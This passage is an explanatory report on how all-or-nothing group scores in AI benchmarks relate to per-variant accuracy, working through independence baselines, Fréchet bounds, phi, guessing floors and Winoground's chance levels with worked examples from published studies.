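# Independence baselines for all-or-nothing group scores: separating consistency from accuracy

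## What does an all-or-nothing group score measure?

An AI benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, usually scored by accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Some benchmarks ask each question in several versions and give credit only when the model gets every version right. Test designers have applied this rule to sentences that differ by one word, reworded questions, multiple-choice questions with reordered options, and repeated attempts by AI agents at the same task. The all-or-nothing score is nearly always lower than accuracy, and people often treat it as a measure of how dependable a model is. Whether they are right to do so depends on what else affects the score.

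Papers use different terms, so this report uses the following definitions. An *item* is one underlying problem. A *variant* is one version of it, and all the variants of an item form a *group* (papers also write bundle, bucket or contrast set). *Per-variant accuracy* is the share of variants the model answers correctly, either pooled across variant types or computed separately for each type. The *group score* is the share of groups in which the model answers every variant correctly. The table shows results for an invented model on four items, each with an original question and one edited version.

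| Item | Original | Edited version | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | credit |
| 2 | right | wrong | no credit |
| 3 | right | right | credit |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | no credit |

Five of the eight answers are right, so the pooled per-variant accuracy is 62.5%. It is 75% on the originals and 50% on the edited versions. Two of the four groups are entirely correct, so the group score is 50%. Item 2 scores zero, the same as item 4, although the model answered one of its two variants correctly.

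### Why evaluators score in groups

On a yes/no test where half of the correct answers are yes, a model that always answers yes scores 50%, whatever the questions are. If each question is paired with a near-copy that has the opposite answer, the model gets exactly one question in each pair right, so its all-or-nothing group score is zero.

Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026) built such near-copies for *DecisionPivot*, which tests models that make small decisions inside larger software systems. In one pair, a shopper wants a product whose price plus shipping stays below 500.84 Swedish kronor. The price is 476.80. A shipping fee of 24.03 brings the total to 500.83, so the correct answer is yes; a fee of 24.05 brings it to 500.85, so the correct answer is no. The model Perplexity Decider gave yes a probability of 0.86 in the first case and 0.84 in the second, so it answered yes twice. Clef 27B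 gave yes a probability of 0.09 both times and answered no twice. Each model got one answer right and scored zero for the pair.

Pairing also makes guessing less likely to succeed. A coin toss gets a balanced yes/no question right half the time, but both members of a pair only a quarter of the time. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used this as one argument for group scoring on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense from 2012. Its questions come as twin sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "large". The model must work out what "it" refers to, and the changed word switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The standard evaluation scored each twin separately, but Elazar and colleagues gave the pair the lower of its two scores. They reasoned that success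 on both twins is better evidence of understanding, and that failure on one makes success on the other suspicious.

All-or-nothing scoring protects only partly against *shortcuts*, which are rules that yield correct answers without using the feature the test should measure, because some shortcuts work on every variant in a group. Elazar and colleagues deleted the two candidate objects from the Winograd sentences, leaving nonsense such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The language model RoBERTa-large still got 40% of the pairs right, against 25% by chance. The remaining wording was apparently enough to answer both sentences correctly in many pairs.

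The name "contrast set" comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which extends the linguistic idea of a minimal pair, two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning. Gardner and colleagues were concerned that datasets have gaps. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from the other, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it does. A model can learn that pattern in training, and using it will raise the model's score on a test set drawn from the same collection. Gardner and colleagues therefore asked experts to edit existing test questions slightly, so that the correct answer changes but the surface cues remain.

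In one of their ten datasets, a model is given two photographs and must judge whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence describes two similar chow dogs face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes it false. The model LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited questions, but it got only 30.1% of the groups entirely right. On film reviews, one of four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, human accuracy was 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after, so the edits had not simply made the questions harder for people. Part of LXMERT's fall from 61.1% to 30.1% occurs because the groups hold about three variants on average, and every additional variant is another chance to fail the whole group. Gardner and colleagues also caution that, although failing a group shows that the model has the rule wrong somewhere near that question,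 passing one does not confirm that it has the rule right, because the experts cannot write every possible edit.

### Four kinds of group

Contrast sets consist mostly of *label-changing variants*, whose correct answer differs from the original's. *NaturalBench* (2024), a test of models that read images, groups two pictures with two questions, and each question has a different answer for each picture. It gives separate credit for answering a question correctly on both pictures, for answering both questions about a picture correctly, and for getting all four combinations right. A model that ignores the pictures cannot earn the first or third kind of credit. *TwinPast* (2026) applies the idea to video, with pairs of clips that begin differently but end the same way, so that only the earlier part determines the answer.

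Paraphrases are *label-preserving variants*, meaning that they change the wording but not the correct answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote 328 phrasings for 38 kinds of fact in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. For example, a model should name the same television channel for a series whether the sentence uses "premiere" or "originally air". In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models a list of statements about who stands in front of whom, then a second list in which "Amy is in front of Bob" had become "Bob is behind Amy". The question and its answer were the same for both lists.

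A model that always answers yes passes no label-changing pairs, because one member of each pair has the answer no. On paraphrases of balanced yes/no questions, it gets both members right when the answer is yes and both wrong when the answer is no, so it passes half of the groups. That is the same as its accuracy on single questions, so grouping paraphrases does not penalize a fixed answer.

The third kind of group repeats one question with its options rotated. *MMBench* (2023) introduced this procedure, called CircularEval, because blind guessing yields 25% on four-option questions and many models favour a particular letter. The model answers each four-option question four times, with the options shifted by one place each time, and earns credit only if it is right every time. The correct answer keeps its content but changes letter, so a model that always picks A fails every group, much as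 it would with label-changing edits. The rule is still in use. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions in Polish, and *PEARL* (2026) places the correct option once in each of four positions, padding shorter questions with empty options.

Some evaluators rotate the options without applying the all-or-nothing rule. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) reports the average over all rotations, arguing that requiring success on every rotation would lower scores unfairly because a question with many options would be almost impossible to pass by chance. Averaging evens out a model's preference for one letter, but it discards information about whether the model's right answers fall on the same questions each time.

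The fourth kind consists of repeated runs of one task. The variants can have identical wording because an AI agent's behaviour is partly random, so two attempts may end differently. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Its counterpart pass@k, common in programming tests, requires only one of the attempts to succeed. Pass^k suits a service that must work for every customer, while pass@k suits a setting where someone can check several attempts and keep the good one.

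### Equal scores from unequal models

Five pairs are enough to show that accuracy only loosely determines a group score. The patterns below follow an example in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023). Each cell gives the number of correct answers in a pair.

| Model | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Answers right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
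| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 5 |

Models A and B both have a group score of 40%, but their accuracies are 40% and 70%. This is the highest group score Model A could get, because its four right answers out of ten can complete at most two pairs. It is the lowest Model B could get, because its three mistakes can affect at most three of the five pairs. Models B and C have the same accuracy, 70%, but C completes one more pair because two of its mistakes fall in the same pair.

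The same patterns occur in practice. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran models eight times on each of its financial auditing tasks. Grok 4.6 passed 47% of single attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 28%, but each of the three passed all eight runs on 18% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed 29% of single attempts, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of the tasks and Kimi K3 on none. More than half of GLM-5.2's successes therefore came from tasks that it never failed, while all of Kimi K3's came from tasks that it also failed at least once.

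### Two meanings of "consistency"

Johnson and Marasović remark that the word "consistency" has too many uses in language research. Two of those uses cause most of the confusion here. Gardner and colleagues call a model consistent on a contrast set when it is right on every variant, so the "consistency" percentage they report is the group score. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues call a model consistent when it gives the same answer to two paraphrases, correct or not. Their simplest comparison method always gives the most frequent answer for each kind of fact, so it is 100% consistent in their sense, but it is only 23.1% accurate. They separately report the share of facts that a model gets right under all phrasings, which is also 23.1% for this method.

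*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the second meaning to repeated runs. Its measure of outcome consistency is highest when an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task and lowest when the agent succeeds half the time, so an agent that fails every task on every run gets the highest possible score.

Here, a *group score* counts an item as correct only if the model is right on every variant. *Consistency* means a model's tendency, given its accuracy, to be right on all variants of an item or wrong on all of them. This is close to giving the same answer to every variant, except on label-changing pairs, where a model that repeats its answer gets one variant right and the other wrong.

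Jiang and Zhai measure the distinction by sorting pairs into three categories: both answers right, both wrong, and exactly one right. The group score is the share of pairs in the first category, and agreement in correctness is the share in the first two combined. In their ordering test, GPT-5-mini got both answers right in 54.6% of pairs, both wrong in 12.6%, and exactly one right in 32.9%. Rewriting the question turned a right answer into a wrong one in 278 pairs and did the reverse in 314. These changes nearly cancelled in the averages, so accuracy was similar on the original questions (70.0%) and the rewritten ones (72.0%). Those two accuracies alone don't determine the group score, which could have been anything from 42% to 70%.

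For label-changing pairs, *TwinPast* splits the group score differently. It measures the share of pairs on which a model gives two different valid answers, then the share of those pairs on which both answers are right. In one of its results, the answers differed on 59.64% of pairs and both were right on 29.87% of these, for a group score of 17.82%. The model gave different answers far more often than it got both right, either because it responded to some difference between the clips or because its answers varied from call to call.

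### What moves a group score

Accuracy has the largest effect on group scores when models differ widely in accuracy. In Zhuang and colleagues' list of 40 decision models, the top model got 94.0% of single answers right and completed 86.9% of its groups, while the bottom model got 41.1% right and completed 3.5%.

The second influence is dependence between variants, meaning whether success on one variant of an item makes success on another more or less likely, among items that are equally hard for the model. A model that has learned a fact firmly may recall it under any phrasing, which makes right answers cluster and raises the group score. A tendency to answer yes lowers the score on label-changing pairs, because yes is the right answer to only one member of each pair.

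The third influence is difficulty spread, which is how much the chance of a correct answer differs from item to item. It can raise a group score even if the variants have no connection beyond belonging to the same item. Suppose one agent has an even chance on every task, while another always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 50%. If every repeat of a task must succeed, the second agent passes half of the tasks however many repeats there are, while the first agent's pass rate falls toward zero as repeats are added. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these differences between tasks from the run-to-run noise within a task, and point out that the average hides them. In their example, an agent averages 35% by succeeding 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the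 time on the remaining quarter.

*Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, shows such a spread. In eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, the model listed as Opus fully passed six tasks every time, eleven some of the time, and eight never. If each attempt had been a coin toss, the model would have passed all eight attempts on about one task in 256. In the same setting, the model listed as Gemini passed 19 tasks some of the time and none every time.

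Models with similar accuracy can have different group scores for reasons other than consistency. In *DecisionPivot*, Eval Engine Decision-4B and d1-3B got 43.9% and 43.7% of single answers right, but got every answer right in 12.9% and 6.8% of their groups. The first model has input restrictions that leave some of its predictions missing or cut short, and a missing prediction counts as wrong. It may have failed whole groups of longer cases this way, leaving its right answers concentrated in groups of shorter ones. Its group score was only 3.9% on the hardest level, where cases are larger, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

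A first step towards separating the three influences is to hold accuracy fixed and calculate the group score that would result if correctness on one variant carried no information about correctness on the others. This score is the *independence baseline*. The observed group score minus the baseline is the *excess*, which can be negative. Johnson and Marasović make a similar comparison by counting all the ways an equally accurate model could distribute its right answers over the pairs. They acknowledge that the count treats all questions as equally difficult, although real questions vary in difficulty.

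## What group score would independent errors produce?

Suppose a model answers 90% of the original questions and 50% of the edited versions correctly. If success on an original doesn't help predict success on its edited version, the model gets half of the edited versions right whether or not it got the originals right. Out of 100 items, it gets 90 originals right and half of the edited versions of those 90. It therefore gets both versions right for 45 of the 100 items, so the independence baseline for the group score is 45%.

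A third variant works the same way. If the model gets 80% of the third variants right, whatever happened on the first two, it keeps 80% of the 45 groups, which leaves 36. For k variant types with accuracies p₁, p₂, …, pₖ, the baseline is the product:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The assumptions that define "independent" here form what statisticians call a *null model*. This one assumes that each variant type has a single success rate, which applies to every item regardless of how the evaluated model did on that item's other variants. It therefore ignores differences in difficulty between items. The expected group score is the product of these success rates, which is p to the power k when all k variant types have the same accuracy p.

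| Accuracy on every variant type | Baseline, k = 2 | Baseline, k = 3 | Baseline, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 36.0% | 21.6% | 13.0% |
| 70% | 49.0% | 34.3% | 24.0% |
| 80% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 41.0% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 72.9% | 65.6% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 85.7% | 81.5% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 96.1% |

A model with 80% accuracy and independent errors would score 41% on groups of four, so a score that low need not mean the model is erratic. All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies differences between models. If errors are independent, moving from 80% to 90% accuracy adds 10 points on single questions and almost 25 points on groups of four.

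When a dataset has groups of different sizes, the baseline has to be calculated for each size and averaged over the groups, because using the average size gives a lower number. With 80% accuracy, if half of the groups have two variants and half have four, the baseline is 52.5%. Treating every group as having three variants gives 51.2%.

### Separate accuracies and pooled accuracy

Many papers report only one accuracy, pooled over all variants. Raising that number to the power k overstates the baseline when the variants differ in accuracy. In the opening example, the accuracies are 0.9 and 0.5, so the baseline is 45%, but squaring the pooled accuracy of 70% gives 49%. If a pair's two accuracies are m + d and m − d, where m is their average, their product is m² − d². Squaring the average therefore overstates the baseline by d², the square of half the difference between the accuracies. In the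 example, d is 0.2 and d² is 0.04, or four points.

The error has no equally short formula for larger groups, but the pooled accuracy still overstates the baseline unless all the accuracies are equal. For example, four variant types with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 50% and 50% have a baseline of 20.3%, while the pooled accuracy gives 24.0%.

An error of this size can reverse a conclusion. If the model with accuracies of 90% and 50% completes 47% of its pairs, its excess is +2 points against the correct baseline and −2 points against the pooled one. An evaluator using the pooled figure would look for a reason why the model's correct answers coincide less often than independence predicts, when they actually coincide slightly more often.

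Repeated runs of one task are an exception. Every attempt comes from the same process, so there are no variant types to separate and pooled accuracy is the right input. Paraphrases are harder to handle because their types can be unlabeled. For example, a dataset might contain two variants of every item, a plainly worded one that the model gets right 90% of the time and a clumsy one that it gets right 50% of the time, listed in random order without labels. The first and second positions would each have an accuracy of 70%, so even multiplying their separate accuracies would give 49%. Independent errors would produce 45%, and the four-point difference comes only from the missing labels.

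### The range that accuracy allows

Models A and B in the previous section showed that accuracy alone limits the group score. If a model gets 80% of the items right on each of two variant types, it passes 80% of the groups when its errors on the two types fall in the same groups, and 60% when they fall in different groups. The group score must therefore lie between 60% and 80%, and the independence baseline of 64% is near the bottom of that range.

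The group score cannot exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies, because a group counts only if every answer in it is correct, including the one on the hardest variant type. It cannot fall below 100% minus the sum of the error rates, or below zero if that sum is more than 100%. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. If accuracy is 80% on each variant type, the group score can range from 40% to 80% with three types and from 20% to 80% with four.

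The group score can usually move further in one direction from the baseline than in the other. For two variants at 80% accuracy, the baseline is 64%, and the excess can range from −4 to +16 points. A group score of 60.5% is only 3.5 points below the baseline but close to the minimum possible score of 60%.

When the accuracies are far apart, the group score can't differ much from the independence baseline. At 90% and 50%, the baseline is 45% and the group score has to fall between 40% and 50%, so the excess is at most 5 points either way. This limit isn't visible from the pooled accuracy of 70%, which alone is consistent with a group score of up to 70%.

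### Covariance and phi

For pairs, the excess is the same thing as a standard statistical quantity. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then multiply the two scores for each item. The result is 1 only when both answers are right, so the average of these products over all items is the group score. *Covariance* is defined as the average of the products minus the product of the averages, and the two averages here are the two accuracies. Rearranging the definition gives:

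group score = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

The covariance also equals the share of pairs with both answers right times the share with both wrong, minus the share with only the first right times the share with only the second right. In the four-item table near the start of the previous section, those shares are 50%, 25%, 25% and 0%, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0 = 0.125. The accuracies there were 75% and 50%, so the baseline is 37.5%, and adding the covariance of 12.5 points gives the observed group score of 50%.

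*Phi* is the correlation between two right-or-wrong outcomes. It divides the covariance by a measure of how much each outcome varies:

phi = covariance / √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Phi is 0 under independence and 1 when, on each item, the model gets both variants right or both wrong. In the four-item table it is 0.58. It is undefined if the model gets every question of one type right, or every one wrong, because the formula then divides by zero.

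The variants' accuracies can restrict phi to less than the full range from −1 to 1, just as they restrict the group score. With two variants at 80%, phi can be anywhere from −0.25 to 1. At 90% and 50%, it can only lie between −0.33 and 0.33. A phi of 0.33 therefore means that the model's successes overlap as much as possible at 90% and 50%, but only moderately at 80% and 80%.

The same phi can produce very different excesses. A phi of 0.5 adds 12.5 points to the group score when both accuracies are 50%, but only 2.4 points when both are 95%. A very accurate model can therefore have a small excess even when the correlation is strong.

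### Groups of three or more

With three or more variants, the accuracies and pairwise correlations together don't determine the group score. The three invented models below each get 50% of every variant type right. For any two variants, each model gets both right in 25% of items, as independence predicts, so phi is zero for every pair.

| Model | How its results fall | Group score |
|---|---|---|
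| D | A quarter of items right on all three variants; the rest right on exactly one, each variant equally often | 25% |
| E | All eight possible patterns equally common | 12.5% |
| F | A quarter of items wrong on all three variants; the rest right on exactly two, each pair equally often | 0% |

Only Model E matches the product rule, which requires the success rate on each variant to be the same whatever the results on the others. For Model D, one result does not help to predict another, but any two results determine the third. For example, whenever Model D got the first two variants right, it also got the third right.

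The full formula for three variants shows what the pairs leave out. Write c₁₂ for the covariance between the first two variants, and so on:

group score = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁c₂₃ + p₂c₁₃ + p₃c₁₂ + t

The last term, t, depends on all three outcomes together. It is the average over items of (x₁ − p₁)(x₂ − p₂)(x₃ − p₃), where each x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is +0.125 for Model D, 0 for Model E and −0.125 for Model F. A table of pairwise phi values is still useful for finding which variants have correlated outcomes, but calculating the excess for larger groups requires counting complete groups.

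### Guessing floors

Applying the product rule to a guesser's accuracies also gives a *guessing floor*, the group score of a model that knows nothing. A group in *NaturalBench* needs four answers, one for each question on each picture, and each answer has two options. A model that guesses at random gets all four right with probability 1/16, or 6.25%.

*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), which adapts tests of human cognition for models that read images, uses the same arithmetic. One of its tests turns the question of whether A matches B into four statements: A matches B, A differs from B, B matches A, and B differs from A. A model must judge all four correctly, and the stated chance level is again 6.25%. Another test groups 400 yes/no questions into 80 sets of five, with a chance level of about 3.1% per set. Across all the tests, changes of this kind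 lower the average chance level from 22.47% to 2.89%.

These floors depend on how the model guesses. The 6.25% floor for the four statements assumes a separate coin toss for each. A model that tossed one coin to decide whether A and B match, then judged all four statements accordingly, would get all four right half the time. A model that always answered yes would never get all four right. All three ways of guessing get 50% of single answers right. A group score of 30% would be far above the published floor, but it could come from a model that judges the four statements consistently and can barely tell whether the figures match.

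Rotating the options of a multiple-choice question raises a similar issue, because a guesser may favour some letters over others. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 language models on 500 four-option questions using CircularEval, which passes a question only if the model answers correctly under every rotation. Ali notes that a guesser with any fixed letter preference passes a question with probability at most 1/256, or about 0.39%.

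Suppose the guesser picks A, B, C and D with probabilities a, b, c and d, which add up to 1 and stay the same for every question and rotation. Each pick is independent of the others. Over the four rotations, the correct answer occupies each letter once, so to get all four right, the guesser must pick A in one rotation, B in another, and so on. The probability of this is a × b × c × d.

By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of n non-negative numbers is at most the nth power of their average. For four numbers, the pair formula from earlier proves this. The product of two numbers equals the square of their average minus the square of half their difference, so ab is at most ((a + b)/2)² and cd is at most ((c + d)/2)². Therefore abcd is at most ((a + b)/2 × (c + d)/2)². By the same formula, the product of those two averages is at most ((a + b + c + d)/4)², which is (1/4)²,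 or 1/16, so abcd is at most (1/16)², or 1/256. The guesser reaches this limit only by picking all four letters equally often.

Any preference for particular letters makes a guesser less likely to pass a question. A guesser that picks A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time passes only 0.07% of questions, although it still gets 25% of single answers right on average over the rotations.

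The example with 70% on A also shows how much the choice of variant types matters. If the correct letters are evenly spread in the original test, this guesser has 25% accuracy in every rotation, and the product of the four accuracies is 0.39%. If the same answers are grouped by the letter of the correct option, the accuracies are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and their product is the true 0.07%. The letter is therefore the better way to define a variant type for rotated options.

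The bound does not apply to a model that guesses by content. For example, a model that picks one option at random and keeps choosing it when its letter changes passes 25% of questions. The bound also does not cover questions where the model has partial information about the answer, because, as Ali points out, a letter preference may still affect which option it chooses.

### Winoground, where the product is the wrong baseline

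The product rule fails when two scores reuse the same measurements. A well-known case is the image-text test *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Each of its 400 groups has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model gives a similarity score to each of the four image-caption pairs.

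| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0 | w (correct) | x |
| Image 1 | y | z (correct) |

A group passes the *text* test if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one (w > x and z > y). It passes the *image* test if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other one (w > y and z > x). The group score requires passing both tests.

Suppose a model draws each of the four numbers independently from the same distribution, with no ties. It passes the text test with probability 1/4, because two separate comparisons must both come out right and each does so with probability 1/2. The same argument gives 1/4 for the image test. Under the product rule, the chance level of the group score would be 1/16.

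The correct figure is 1/6. Four numbers can be ordered from highest to lowest in 24 ways, all equally likely here. The group score requires w and z to be the two highest. There are two ways to order w and z in the top two places and two ways to order x and y in the bottom two, so 4 of the 24 orders meet the requirement.

Six of the 24 orders pass the text test:

- w, z, x, y
- w, z, y, x
- z, w, x, y
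- z, w, y, x
- w, x, z, y
- z, y, w, x

The first four orders also pass the image test. A random model that passes the text test therefore passes the image test with probability 2/3, compared with 1/4 overall. In the two orders that fail, one image scores higher than the other with both captions.

*Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) splits the four similarity scores into parts that make this dependence easier to see. One part, h = (w + z − x − y)/4, measures how far the correct pairings outscore the swapped ones. Two others, c and r, measure general preferences for one caption and for one image. A group passes the text test when h > |c| and the image test when h > |r|. Because h appears in both conditions, a high value helps a group pass both tests, and a negative value makes it fail both.

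The next table compares the group score with the product of the text and image scores. The figures for VinVL, CLIP and people come from Thrush and colleagues, and those for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking come from *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026).

| | Text | Image | Group | Text × image | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 6.3% | 0.56 |
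| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| VinVL | 37.75% | 17.75% | 14.5% | 6.7% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 74.5% | 72.0% | 62.8% | 53.6% | 0.47 |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0.64 |

VinVL had the highest group score of the models in the 2022 paper, at 14.5%. That is more than twice the product of its text and image scores, an excess of 7.8 points. The excess is no evidence of consistency, because random scores produce an even larger ratio and a higher phi (0.56, against 0.42 for VinVL). VinVL's group score is also slightly below the 16.7% that random scores would get.

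Thrush and colleagues used the correct group chance level, but Bhattacharya still gives it as about 6.3%, the naive product. In Bhattacharya's run, CLIP has a group score of 9.0%, which is above that figure but well below the correct level. The error matters less for recent models such as Qwen3-VL, whose scores are far above both levels.

A null model for this test has to start from the four similarity scores. The expected group score depends on the relative sizes of h, c and r, which the text and image scores do not determine. Correcting the chance level therefore does not provide a baseline for a model that scores above chance on text or image.

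### The group matching score

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, also worked out the chance level for larger sets. With k images and k captions, random scores pass the group test with probability (k − 1)!/(2k − 1)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This is 1/6 for k = 2 and 1/60 for k = 3. They considered this test too demanding and proposed a *group matching score*, which gives credit if the correct one-to-one assignment of captions to images has the highest total similarity of all such assignments. For two images and two captions, the condition is w + z > x + y.

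Two images and two captions have two possible assignments, and random scores favour each equally often, so the chance level is 1/2. For k images and k captions, it is 1/k!. The new score is never stricter than the old ones. If w > x and z > y, then w + z > x + y, so every group that passes the text test also passes the matching test. The same is true of the image test.

Zhu and colleagues also described a way to turn a matching success into an ordinary group success. The model picks the assignment with the higher total, and further training on that assignment adjusts the model's similarity scores until all four comparisons match it. The procedure does not use the correct answers, but it does rely on each caption belonging to exactly one image.

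On Winoground, the model SigLIP-B16 rose from 10.25% under the usual group score to 67% under matching, and GPT-4.1 rose from 69.75% to 91.38%. Zhu and colleagues presented GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above the human score of 85.5%. On ColorSwap, a test with the same format in which the captions swap colours, SigLIP-B16 rose from 30.33% to 88%.

Part of these gains comes from the higher chance level. A model that produces random numbers goes from 16.7% to 50%, a gain of 33 points without any ability. SigLIP-B16 gains more than that on Winoground, 57 points, which moves it from 6 points below chance to 17 points above. *Test-Time Matching*, the conference version (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2026), also includes results for CLIP-B32 on four sets of images that test spatial relations. But on two of them its score rose from 0% to 40.78% and from 0% to 47.06%, both below the 50% that guessing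 would give.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human figure of 85.5% is a group score, while GPT-4.1's 91.38% is a matching score. People passed the text test on 89.5% of the groups, so a matching score calculated from the same ratings would be at least 89.5%, and GPT-4.1 would lead by at most 1.88 points. The human raters also saw only one image and one caption at a time, so they could not use the one-to-one pairing. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions together.

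A more basic disagreement is about what the test should measure. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues already held that standard scores underestimate models, but they wrote that there was "nothing wrong" with using the ordinary group score and called the gap between the two scores an "arbitrage opportunity". In the 2026 version, they argued that the ordinary score imposes unnecessary constraints and counts correct matchings as wrong.

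Anudeep and Poddar give an example that counts against treating matching as a simple correction. Let w = 0.4, x = 0.2, y = 0.3 and z = 0.2. Both images score higher with caption 0, so a model asked to caption the second image would choose the wrong caption. The correct assignment still wins, by 0.6 to 0.5, because the first image favors its correct caption by 0.2, while the second favors the wrong one by only 0.1. Matching gives the model credit for a process of elimination that is possible only when the captions and images are known to pair off, which isn't the case when a person uploads a single photograph.

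The matching score does contain real information, however. Anudeep and Poddar found that CLIP ViT-B/32 matched 258 of the 400 Winoground groups correctly, or 64.5%, which is too far above 50% to be luck. In 213 of the 355 groups where it failed the image test, the correct assignment still scored higher than the wrong one. The model failed these groups because one image had higher similarity with both captions, and this offset was larger than the difference between the assignments. Anudeep and Poddar recommend reporting the matching score alongside the original image score, since the two measure different properties of the same four similarities.

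They also found a way to remove most of the effect of the offset without changing which caption each image prefers. A model like CLIP represents each image and caption as a list of numbers, and their method removes from each image's list the component that points towards the average of the two captions. For two images and two captions, the group score then equals the original text score. CLIP's group score rose from 9% to 31%, and all the gain came from groups in which both images already preferred the right caption. Chance also rose, from 1/6 to 1/4, so the new score is 6 points above chance.

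## How large is a deviation, and could it be chance?

A model whose errors are independent will rarely score exactly the baseline. If it has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly in a test of 100 pairs, the baseline is 42.25%, but luck alone can move the group score by several points. An evaluator who finds an excess has to ask whether luck could have produced it and how strong a link between the variants it represents. These questions need different statistics because how easily a link can be distinguished from luck depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the link.

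### Counting the arrangements

Johnson and Marasović proposed a measure called *relative consistency*, which accounts for chance. It compares the model's group score with the scores that would result if the same number of right answers were distributed at random across the questions.

Models B and C in the first section each got seven of ten answers right on five pairs. Seven right answers can fall on ten questions in 120 ways, of which 80 complete two pairs and 40 complete three. Relative consistency is the share of these arrangements that complete no more pairs than the model did. Model C completed three pairs, so it scores 100%. Model B completed two, the fewest possible with seven right answers, but still scores 67% because the measure counts ties in the model's favour, and ties are common in a very small test.

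For n pairs and a right answers, the total number of arrangements is C(2n, a), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things out of x. The number of arrangements that complete exactly c pairs is:

C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

The first factor is the number of ways to choose the c complete pairs, which contain 2c right answers. The remaining a − 2c right answers must all be in different pairs, since two in the same pair would complete it. The second factor is the number of ways to choose those pairs, and the last accounts for the right answer in each being on either question. For Model C, the formula gives 10 × 2 × 2 = 40.

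Johnson and Marasović illustrate the measure with two models on 100 pairs. The first has 65% accuracy and a group score of 45%, and the second has 75% accuracy and a group score of 55%. The second is the better model to use, since both of its scores are higher. But if the correct answers were arranged randomly, an average of 42.1 pairs would be fully correct at 65% accuracy and 56.2 at 75%, so the first model is above the random average for its accuracy and the second is below. Their relative consistencies are 93.0% and 37.1%. If the models came from different training methods, the first method would have produced the stronger tendency to get whole pairs right.

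The averages of 42.1 and 56.2 are almost the same as the squared accuracies, 42.25 and 56.25. They are slightly lower because a right answer on one question leaves one fewer right answer for its partner. Relative consistency therefore measures deviations from a baseline that uses pooled accuracy. The standard deviation is only about two pairs in both cases. Johnson and Marasović conclude that a five-point gain in group score with no change in accuracy is a substantial change in behaviour.

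The method extends to groups of more than two variants. The first factor still counts the ways to choose the complete groups, but the other two are replaced by the number of ways to place the remaining right answers without completing another group. To find this number, Johnson and Marasović start with every possible placement, subtract those that complete at least one more group, add back those subtracted twice, and so on. For example, four right answers can be placed in two groups of three in 15 ways, of which 6 complete one group and 9 complete none.

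Johnson and Marasović generally advise against using the measure on larger groups. The results are harder to interpret, and two closely linked variants can give the whole group a high rank even if the others are not linked. This happened in their reanalysis of CondaQA, a reading test about negation.

### Four contrast sets

Johnson and Marasović applied their measure to four of Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, each made up of pairs. In the parsing test, a model decides which word a phrase belongs to, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". In PERSPECTRUM, it decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. In ROPES, it applies a cause and effect described in one passage to a new situation. MC-TACO tests common sense about time.

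The excess and phi in the table use the separate accuracies on original and edited questions. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals for the excess, calculated from the published percentages.

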